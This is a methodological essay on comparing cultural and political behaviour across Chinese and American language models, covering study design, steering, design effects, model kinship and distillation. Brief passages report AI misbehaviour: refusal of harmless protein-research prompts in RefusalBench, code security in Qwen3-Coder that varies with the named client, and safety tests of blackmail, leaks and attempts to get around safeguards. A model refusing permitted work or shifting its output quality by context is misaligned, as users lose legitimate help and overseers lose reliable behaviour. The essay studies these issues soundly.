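To find the effect of a country's text, researchers would train two models from scratch with the same architecture, the same compute and the same quantity of text. One would learn from text written in China and the other from text written in the United States. They could also cross the two kinds of text with two kinds of post-training, which gives four models. Suppose these models got the following scores on a test of Chinese customs:

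| | American post-training | Chinese post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American text | 60% | 62% |
| Chinese text | 70% | 72% |

The Chinese text accounts for ten points and the Chinese post-training for two. The researchers would still have to measure general capability, since a model might learn more mathematics from one country's text than from the other's. They would also have to repeat each training run to see how much the scores vary by chance.

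The main difficulty is that most text from China is in Chinese, so changing the country the training text comes from also changes the language. Translating everything into English would only partly solve this. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes small models trained on English text translated from different languages. The translations keep the content of the original documents, but the collections also differ in subject matter, noise and vocabulary, and the researchers did not separate the effects of these differences from that of the source language. Translation may also remove some of the cultural differences the experiment is meant to study. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained on machine-translated text did worse on tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language.

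The closest experiment so far avoids translation by using news published in English around the world. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained separate models with the same architecture on articles from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, using 41.9 billion tokens for each model. They then measured the models' perplexity on 1,000 unseen articles from each continent. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next words of a text better. Models consistently predicted articles from their own continent better than those from elsewhere.

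This is good evidence that the regional source of text can produce a home advantage without any difference in company, language or compute. It is weaker evidence about culture, because a model can predict African news better just by learning the names of African ministers and football clubs. The models had at most one billion parameters, and continents are much broader than countries. The collection also had about ten million American articles but only four million African ones, so the African model was probably trained on each article more times to reach the same total.

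A second part of the study shows that capability matters even when the training text is the same. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote pairs of questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They told models trained on articles from all four continents which country each question was about, and counted how often the model's preference between the two answers moved the right way for both countries. It did so in 6.0% of pairs for a one-billion-parameter model and 21.4% for a three-billion-parameter model. Labelling each training article with its web address, country and continent raised these figures to only 7.8% and 24.1%. Size mattered much more than the labels, at least for models this small.

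### Models adapted to one language

Adapting an existing model to a new language is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tested five models that other developers had adapted in this way, and compared each with the average of the general models they had tested in the same language. The differences from that average, in logits, were:

| Model | Language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
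|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | +0.33 | +0.65 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | +0.30 | +0.74 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | +0.25 | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.34 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | +0.52 | +0.36 | −0.16 |

All five models had a smaller language penalty than the average general model and answered cultural questions better in their target language than in English. The knowledge advantage was above average for the Greek and Polish models and slightly below average for the Persian and Arabic ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish, but mainly improved language skill in Persian and Arabic.

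That explanation is possible, but the table compares each adapted model with the average for its language, not with the model it was adapted from. Krikri, which is based on a Llama model, has a KnowledgeGap 0.32 above the Greek average. If the Llama model was already that far above the average, the adaptation added nothing, and if it started below the average, the adaptation added more than the table suggests. The same problem applies to the other four adapted models. The Arabic average also seems to include the two Jais models from the UAE, which have an unusually large knowledge advantage. Without them, the average was 0.65, so AceGPT's score of 0.54 would be only 0.11 below it.

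The gaps can also change because a model gets worse at English. Suppose a model's ability on general questions is 1.0 in English and 0.2 in Greek, and adaptation changes these to 0.8 and 0.3. GlobalGap improves by 0.3, from −0.8 to −0.5, but two-thirds of that improvement comes from the drop in English. Running the same test on the base version of each model would show how much of the change came from each language.

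Even a before-and-after comparison would not show where a fact came from. A Persian-adapted model might know a Persian custom from its new Persian text, or it might have learned it in English and become able to use it in Persian. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a design that separates these explanations by controlling which facts are in the training data:

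transfer effect = accuracy with the fact in the English text − accuracy without it there

In both conditions, the researchers remove the fact from the Persian text and try to rule out shortcuts that would let the model guess it. If accuracy in Persian is 45% with the English source and 30% without it, the transfer effect is 15 percentage points. If the Persian text still contained the fact, the model might score 80% with or without the English source, which would then seem to have no effect.

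### At what stage the lean appears

Studies that compare one model at several stages of training suggest that some of its cultural lean comes from post-training. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?" and let each model choose which place to write about. Another model then listed the countries in each answer.

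The study first tested eight finished models in 24 languages. Between 43% and 78% of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The other answers were mostly about Japan or the United States, regardless of where the model was made. Among these other answers, DeepSeek mentioned Japan 2,104 times and China 608 times, and Qwen mentioned them 1,861 and 434 times. Four American models each mentioned China between 237 and 560 times, so the Chinese models did not mention China much more than the American ones did.

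The researchers then compared earlier and later versions of the same models, in English only. The OLMo models were the most useful because their developer publishes versions from three stages: after training on bulk text, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and after the rest of post-training. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly over countries. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers concentrated on the United States and Japan, and the later steps did little to reverse this. The finished versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models also focused more on these two countries than their base versions did.

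The size of the change is uncertain, partly because of how Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured it. They used normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model mentions all its countries equally often and 0 if it mentions only one. For OLMo-2-32B, normalised entropy fell from .77 in the base model to .71 in the finished one. But the finished model mentioned 161 countries and the base model only 88. If the normalisation divides by the highest value possible for the number of countries mentioned, as is usual, the unnormalised entropy rose from about 3.4 to 3.6. In the other three OLMo comparisons both measures fell, so the increase in concentration is probably real.

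But the effect may not have a cultural cause. A base model continues text in one of many plausible ways, while fine-tuning trains a model to give the kind of answer that people rate as good. Fine-tuning may have made Japan a safe example of "a place with traditions". That would change how the model selects examples without changing its knowledge or values.

Comparisons between countries should test base models as well as finished ones. If a Chinese and an American model differ before post-training but not after it, similar fine-tuning may have hidden an effect of their pretraining text. The experiment by Waight and colleagues supports testing both stages, because the effect of the state news remained after English post-training.

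### How much cultural material the training data contains

Fine-tuning may strongly influence cultural answers partly because its data contains few cultural examples. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. They found cultural content in 65.0% of a large multilingual collection of web text, 12.1% of a supervised fine-tuning set called Dolci, 17.9% of a set used to train preferences between answers, and 0.8% of a set used to train reasoning. The later sets are largely mathematics, science and general instructions.

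The drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers labelled whole web pages but only the user's side of the post-training data. A long page has more chances to mention a festival or a dish than a one-line request. The labels are also rough. Three human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural, with agreement between .24 and .57 depending on the language (1 is perfect agreement). But a fall from 65% to under 1% is too large for these problems to explain fully.

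Dolci comes from the developers of OLMo 3, one of the models whose answers narrowed after supervised fine-tuning. India appears more often in Dolci's cultural examples than any other country, including Japan and the United States. The narrowing therefore does not simply reflect how often countries appear in the users' requests. However, the researchers did not label the example answers, which could still favour Japan.

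Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with the largest. The share of cultural content soon stopped rising, but the number of places covered kept growing. Extra languages can add cultural material even when the share stays flat. If 65% of the English text is cultural and a company adds an equal amount of Portuguese text with the same share, the share stays at 65% but the amount of cultural text doubles. The new material is also about different places. Among the cultural web pages with a location, 74% of those in Portuguese were about Brazil, while only 18% of those in English were about the United States and 8% about India.

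Language coverage therefore affects which countries a model learns about more than it affects how much of its data is cultural overall. A researcher also can't use English text in place of American text in the ideal experiment, because most of the cultural material in English text seems to be about other places.

### Whether changing values changes capability

Adjusting for general capability is simplest if a model's values can change without affecting its capability. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested this with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone. They wrote dilemmas with two options, one traditional and one secular, for example, and recorded the activity that each option produced. The average difference between the two gives a direction *v*, and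 steering adds a multiple of it:

new activity = old activity + α × v

A larger α pushes the model further towards secular answers, and a negative one pushes it towards traditional answers. The researchers steered three small models towards the values of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They also tried giving the model a profile of a typical person from the country in the prompt. The share of correct answers on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, averaged over the four countries, was:

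| Setting | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.585 | 0.734 | 0.608 |
| Country profile in the prompt | 0.598 | 0.719 | 0.562 |
| Steering | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.564 |
| Steering and profile together | 0.567 | 0.704 | 0.530 |

Gemma lost 7.8 percentage points in the last setting and Qwen lost 3.0. Dang and colleagues call the loss moderate but bounded. Gemma's loss is too large to be due to chance, while Llama's loss of 1.8 points could easily be. The prompt alone lowered Gemma's score by 4.6 points, so assigning models a nationality, as the questionnaire studies do, may change how well they understand the questions as well as whose opinions they imitate, and by different amounts in different models.

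Values and measured capability are therefore not necessarily independent. In this experiment the change in values came first and the lower score followed, so capability is a mediator. Matching the steered Gemma with a weaker unsteered model would hide part of the effect of steering.

But the result does not show that Vietnamese or Danish values make a model less capable, because adding any direction to a model's internal activity may disturb its calculations. Adding a random direction of the same length would be a useful control. Some of the lost points may also be cultural. The test used equal numbers of culturally sensitive, culture-agnostic and general-knowledge questions, and a model imitating someone in Vietnam might answer a question about American law differently. Separate scores for the culture-agnostic questions would be more informative.

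The values were also hard to change one at a time. When Dang and colleagues steered a model along one of the two axes of the World Values Survey map, it moved 72–81% as far along the other. The two axes also have a correlation of .47 across real countries, so the models may have learned a connection that exists among people.

Fine-tuning on cultural material can also lower general scores. Sahu and colleagues further trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on only the cultural examples from a translated version of Dolci. It improved by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but lost 0.8 points on everyday cultural facts, 1.6 on a short version of Global-MMLU and 5.0 on mathematics. Only about 3% of the mathematics examples in Dolci count as cultural, so selecting the cultural examples removed nearly all the mathematics. The drop in mathematics may have come from this removal rather than from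 the cultural material itself.

Their second experiment did not have this problem. They trained two copies of a base model on the full dataset, but for one copy they labelled each example with its culture, place, subject and task. The copy trained with labels scored 8.0 points higher on social norms, 2.3 points higher on Global-MMLU, the same on mathematics and 1.0 point lower on everyday facts. A model can therefore improve on one cultural test without losing general capability. However, the labels covered more than culture, so the gain may not be due to the cultural labels.

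### Training models to reason in a culture's language

A model may also know a custom but fail to recall it because it reasons in English. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the language they reason in, while trying not to teach them new facts. They first had each model translate 200 of its own reasoning texts into 30 languages and learn to reason in the language they specified. The model then answered cultural questions twice, once reasoning in English and once in a language associated with the culture. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the better answer and trained the original model on it.

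The final test questions were in English. On CulturalBench, which covers 45 regions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 70.9% to 72.7%, Qwen3-14B's from 78.2% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's from 81.3% to 82.0%. The facts that the models recalled in their reasoning were also more often correct, and for the smallest model the share of correct facts rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning in a culture's language still helps as models get larger. When they counted only the questions on which a model switched language, the net benefit was about the same at all three sizes. But the total gain at 32 billion parameters was only 0.7 points, so the advantage may matter little in practice for the strongest models.

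The training probably taught the models more than which language to reason in. A judge selected the better answers by comparing them with known cultural facts, so the training rewarded correct facts as well as useful languages. Two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen and Llama bases improved by 15 and 16 points on CulturalBench even when they answered without reasoning, where the reasoning language cannot matter. The three Qwen3 models changed by less than two points without reasoning, so their results are better evidence for an effect of language.

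The choice of capability test matters when comparing the original versions of the two DeepSeek models. The one with the Qwen base beat the one with the Llama base by 20 points on grade-school mathematics in ten languages, but trailed it by 19 points on CulturalBench. The same Chinese company fine-tuned both, so the gap probably comes from the bases. Alibaba had specialised the Qwen base for mathematics, which is a simpler explanation than the bases' countries of origin.

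### Removing a political lean from Qwen

Other developers have retrained Chinese models to change their political answers, which tests whether the political lean can be separated from the rest of the model. Some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China, but Ozerov found that the original lean could still reappear. The American company Perplexity also retrained a DeepSeek model to remove censorship, but its answers in Chinese still included the claim that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times", according to China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025).

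If the lean returns when the model is tested in Chinese, this suggests that the retraining changed how the model answers in some settings without removing what it had learned. Testing only in English would then make the retraining look more successful than it was.

The retrained models' general scores matter more for separating politics from capability. If a version of Qwen stops repeating official positions and scores as well as before on mathematics and general knowledge, low capability did not cause the political lean. If its general scores also fall, its political answers may have changed because it became less consistent.

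There is little good public evidence from experiments of this kind. The company CTGT trained smaller models on the outputs of Chinese ones and compared them on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the new models did well on tests of financial reasoning but scored far below the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models. The new models were also smaller, so that gap can't be attributed to removing censorship. A fair test would train a second model of the same size on the same outputs, with the censored answers left in.

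*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports measurements that two companies made and released in October 2026. Both companies sell or publish modified versions of Qwen, so they have an interest in finding faults that their own versions correct. Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to political questions in Chinese, then published a version with the censorship removed. Hirundo found that the security of Qwen3-Coder's code changed with the client named in its instructions. Nobody else seems to have replicated either result by the start of November.

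If Hirundo's result holds up, political behaviour and capability would be harder to separate, because Qwen3-Coder's score on a programming test would depend on which client the test named, even with the same weights. Researchers who retrain such a model should therefore run the general tests with several named clients, before and after retraining. They should also test a copy retrained on unrelated text, to see how much further training of any kind changes the scores.

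## How many independent models there are

Few researchers can train their own models, so most comparisons of countries use models that companies have released and count each one as a separate observation. But ten Chinese models may come from only four companies. Models from one company often share training data, post-training methods and safety filters, and some are built directly from others. If a company decides that its models should decline questions about protests, a researcher who counts five of them separately is counting that decision five times.

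Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888, Edward Tylor presented a study of about 350 societies in which certain customs, such as where a married couple lives and which in-laws they avoid, tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of these societies were independent, since some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from shared ancestors. Language models can be related in both ways, since a company may train a new model on another model's answers or start it from the weights of an old one.

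Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance of an average is than it would be with the same number of unrelated observations. If every company supplies *m* models,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of models ÷ design effect

Here ρ is the within-company correlation, the share of the variation among models that is due to differences between companies. It is 0 if two models from the same company are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are interchangeable.

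Suppose ten models come from five companies, two from each, and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.6 = 1.6, so the ten models carry as much information as 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25 unrelated ones. An uneven sample has a smaller effective sample size. If four companies supply four, three, two and one of the ten models, *m* in the formula becomes (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 3, and the effective size falls to about 4.5.

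Testing more models from the same companies helps very little. With 20 models from each of the five companies, the effective sample size is 8.1. Adding more models can't raise it above 8.3, the number of companies divided by ρ.

### Why more answers do not replace more models

A study may collect thousands of answers and still contain little information about a country's models. The uncertainty in a national average has a separate part for each level of the data:

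variance of the average = (company variance ÷ number of companies) + (model variance ÷ number of models) + (run variance ÷ total number of runs)

Suppose the company variance is 6, the model variance is 4 (so ρ is again 0.6), and the variance between repeated runs of one model is 10.

| Design | Variance of the national average |
|---|---|
| 5 companies, 10 models, 20 runs of each | 1.65 |
| 5 companies, 10 models, 2,000 runs of each | 1.60 |
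| 10 companies, 10 models, 20 runs of each | 1.05 |

Drawing ten models from twice as many companies reduces the variance by more than a third, while running every model 100 times as often reduces it by only 3%.

Similarly, doubling the number of human respondents in the study by Haslett and colleagues would give a more precise picture of Chinese and American opinion, but it would not increase the number of Chinese models.

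*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of independent unit can matter with real data. The researchers gave 141 prompts about protein research to 19 models, five times each. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. The 95% interval for this ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when the researchers treated prompts as the independent units, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when they treated models as the units. The effect is clear either way, but the upper limit is about twice the lower one in the first interval and nearly 14 times the lower one in the second.

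Even the wider interval counts the four Claude models separately. Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code 99.8% of the time, and Weidener and colleagues think the refusals come more from the company's service than from the models' weights. If all four models share one filter, they are close to a single observation of how Anthropic handles these requests.

Researchers who treat dependent answers as independent get results that look more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls this general mistake pseudoreplication and presents it as the standard failure at the analysis stage.

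### How closely models are related

Companies don't always disclose what they built a model from, so researchers have tried to infer it from the models' behaviour. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They gave each model the openings of texts about mathematics or code, let it continue each one many times, and recorded the first four characters. They recommend 128 openings with 32 attempts at each. Two models are similar if they tend to continue the same openings in the same way:

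similarity = Σ P₁P₂ ÷ √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a particular continuation, and the sums cover all continuations of all openings. If model A splits evenly between continuations *x* and *y* of one opening, and model B splits evenly between *x* and *z*, their similarity is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. The negative logarithm of the similarity serves as a genetic distance, and a standard algorithm builds a family tree from these distances.

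Yax and colleagues built trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, which largely recovered the known families. For five models descended from Mistral's, the tree had the same branches as the documented history. The distances between models also helped predict their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers tested this by leaving out a whole family at a time, because the scores of related models would otherwise have made a model's own score too easy to predict.

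This is good evidence that related models write similar text. It doesn't show how similar two models' cultural behaviour is, because the openings were about mathematics and code. A tree also gives each model only one line of descent, so it can't properly represent a model with Chinese weights that was trained on American models' answers.

Mistakes are another useful sign of kinship, because two good models will agree on most correct answers whether or not they are related. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

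| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | .127 | .333 |
| Average agreement | .423 | .600 |
| Extra agreement if from the same company | .066 | .022 |
| Extra agreement if built on the same architecture | .076 | not tested |

Sharing a company and sharing an architecture each raised agreement by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. On HELM, the company effect was only a third as large. In another test, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, the company effect was about 0.02 and not statistically significant.

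These figures can't serve as ρ in the design effect, because they measure agreement on exam questions. But they show that grouping models by company accounts for only part of the dependence between them. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A researcher who grouped models by company would have counted these two as independent observations.

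More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. The strongest Chinese and American models may therefore resemble each other partly because they are strong. Comparing only these models could miss a national difference visible among weaker ones.

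### How one company can create a pattern

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Their paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, shows how a small set of related models can affect a result. It compares models' scores on several tests. One measures how often a model recognises that a recorded piece of agent behaviour is harmless. Another rates a model as safer the fewer harmful tasks it completes.

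Across 18 models, the rank correlation between these scores was +0.02. Among the first seven, it had been −0.64, which suggested that models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour were bad at avoiding harmful tasks. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A seemingly strong trade-off among seven models can therefore easily arise by chance from the choice of models.

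The 18 models came from only eight companies, which also affected the results. In a principal component analysis of three safety tests and two capability tests, the harmful-task score pointed in the opposite direction from the other four. This pattern held in 17 of the 18 analyses that each left out one model, and in seven of the eight that each left out one company. It disappeared when Meta's models were left out.

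The individual scores may explain this. Two of Meta's three models recognised only 4% and 11% of the harmless behaviour as harmless, and both were among the three safest models on the harmful tasks. If a researcher removes one of them, the other still supports the pattern, so removing models one at a time is a weak check when each has a closely related model in the sample.

The same thing could happen in a comparison of countries. Three of the five Chinese models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested were versions of Qwen 2.5, so removing one still leaves two Qwen models. If the other two models came from different companies and ρ were 0.6, the five would be equivalent to about 2.9 independent models. Zhang and colleagues' French and UAE results each come from a single company or model family, so no statistical correction can make them results about France or the UAE.

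A ρ of 0.6 may be high, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues also ranked a larger set of models on two kinds of safety, adjusted the ranks for general capability, and looked at the seven companies with at least three models. Company accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% of the variation in how well they resisted prompts designed to get around their safeguards. With so few models per company, some of this could be due to chance. Opinions about divorce might also vary less between companies than safety does, so a researcher should estimate ρ for the behaviour under study.

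### Distillation across borders

Grouping models by company assumes that different companies' models are independent, but distillation undermines this assumption. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They alleged that DeepSeek had drawn on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, that Moonshot AI had collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen. Many of the comparisons between Chinese and American models include models from these three companies.

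A simple calculation shows how distillation could shrink a national difference. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's behaviour comes from its teacher:

score after distillation = (1 − s) × score without distillation + s × teacher's score

Two Chinese companies' models might have scored 66 and 74 on some measure without a teacher, an average of 70. With an American teacher that scores 60 and an *s* of 0.3, they score 64.2 and 69.8, an average of 67. The gap between the Chinese average and the teacher's score shrinks from ten points to seven.

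The gap between the two Chinese models also shrinks, from 8 points to 5.6. Models from different Chinese companies might therefore agree because they learned from the same American models, and a researcher could mistake this agreement for a national trait.

In practice, distillation is unlikely to affect all behaviour equally. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe researchers using American models mainly to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Training on an American model's solutions to programming problems may do little to change how a Chinese model answers questions about family life.

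The report also mentions that Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. If this is common, Chinese models should resemble American ones more in English or Spanish than in Chinese. That could be another reason Ozerov found larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones.

The two governments disagree about the facts. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, said that the accusation of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. It also called distillation a common practice and said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports another kind of borrowing, in which prominent American developers have built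 products on Chinese open models. A researcher has to decide whether to count such a product as American, because of the company that sells it, or Chinese, because of its weights.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap in capability. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

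A comparison of cultures depends on how large *s* is for opinions and refusals, not on whether distillation broke a company's terms of use. There seems to be no public estimate of *s* for these behaviours. Even if distillation explained most of the gain in capability, *s* could be close to zero for political answers, because a Chinese company has strong reasons to decide those answers for itself. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one Chinese base model, one with the American answers and one without, and asking both the cultural questions.

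### Comparing companies before comparing countries

A gap between two national averages deserves to be called national only if it is large compared with the differences between companies in the same country. In the following invented results, each number is the average score of one company's models:

| | Chinese companies | American companies | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
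| Companies differ a lot | 70, 74, 78, 82 | 66, 70, 74, 78 | 4 | −5 to 13 |
| Companies differ little | 75, 76, 76, 77 | 71, 72, 72, 73 | 4 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

The gap is four points in both rows. In the first row, replacing one or two companies could easily remove or reverse it. In the second, every Chinese company scores above every American one, and other companies of the same kind would probably give a similar result.

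The number of companies also limits how strong the evidence can be. There are only 20 ways to divide six companies into three Chinese and three American ones. In two of them, one country's companies all score above the other's, so even a complete separation would happen by chance one time in ten. The chance falls to about 3% with four companies per country and under 1% with five. Asking more questions doesn't change these limits.

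Published results often look more like the first row. In the questionnaire study by Shao and colleagues, the rates of unanswered items differed almost as much between two Chinese companies' models as between the two groups' averages. Chinese models varied even more in *RefusalBench*, where refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Amazon's Nova Pro, an American model, also refused 0.6%. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American models and six Chinese ones on harmless prompts (p = .393). With so few models, this doesn't rule out a moderate national difference, but country alone was a poor predictor of how often a model refused.

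A clear gap between Chinese and American companies' models could have many causes, because the comparison covers only two countries. China and the United States differ in language, law, access to chips, family customs and much else, and each of these differences could explain the gap equally well. Testing 50 companies in each country would measure the gap very precisely but wouldn't favour any one explanation.

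Comparing only two countries also can't show whether the gap between them is unusual. If French and South Korean models typically differed by four points as well, a four-point gap between Chinese and American models would need no special explanation. Waight and colleagues had a better basis for their claim about press freedom, because they compared answers about 37 countries.

### What the remedies cost

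The simplest remedy is to average each company's models and treat the company as one observation. This requires no estimate of ρ, but it may leave only three or four observations per country. It also gives a company with one tested model the same weight as a company with six.

A mixed-effects model like the one Rystrøm and colleagues used, but with baselines for companies as well as models, can use all the data more efficiently. Lin recommends either approach, depending on the question, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters (here, companies) and the correlation within them. With few clusters, the usual cluster-robust standard errors are unreliable, so he recommends correcting them or checking how much the result changes under other assumptions. The resulting interval will often be too wide to settle the question.

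Leaving out one company at a time requires no new data and would have shown Meta's role in the safety audit. But it only tests whether a result depends on one company, and doesn't correct an interval that is too narrow. It can also make a real effect look fragile, because removing one of four companies discards a quarter of a country's evidence. And it won't detect a pattern that several companies share because they distilled the same teacher. To address that, a researcher could group models by similarity in a tree like those of Yax and colleagues. However, this might group models that are alike because they come from the same country, which would remove the effect under study.

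Of these remedies, only adding countries can help separate the explanations for a national gap. Taiwan would be especially informative, since most people there speak Chinese but its companies don't work under mainland law. If Taiwanese models answered like mainland ones on family duties and like American ones on protests, language or shared customs would better explain the first result, and law would better explain the second.

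Few countries have several companies that train strong models from scratch. Many smaller countries' models are adapted from American or Chinese ones, so they are not fully independent cases, which is Galton's problem. The Greek model Krikri, for example, is adapted from Llama. These models also tend to be weaker, which makes it more important to adjust for general capability. Each new language also needs translated questions and checks that they are as difficult as the questions in other languages. A study of ten countries could therefore cost far more than a study of two and still contain fewer than ten independent cases.
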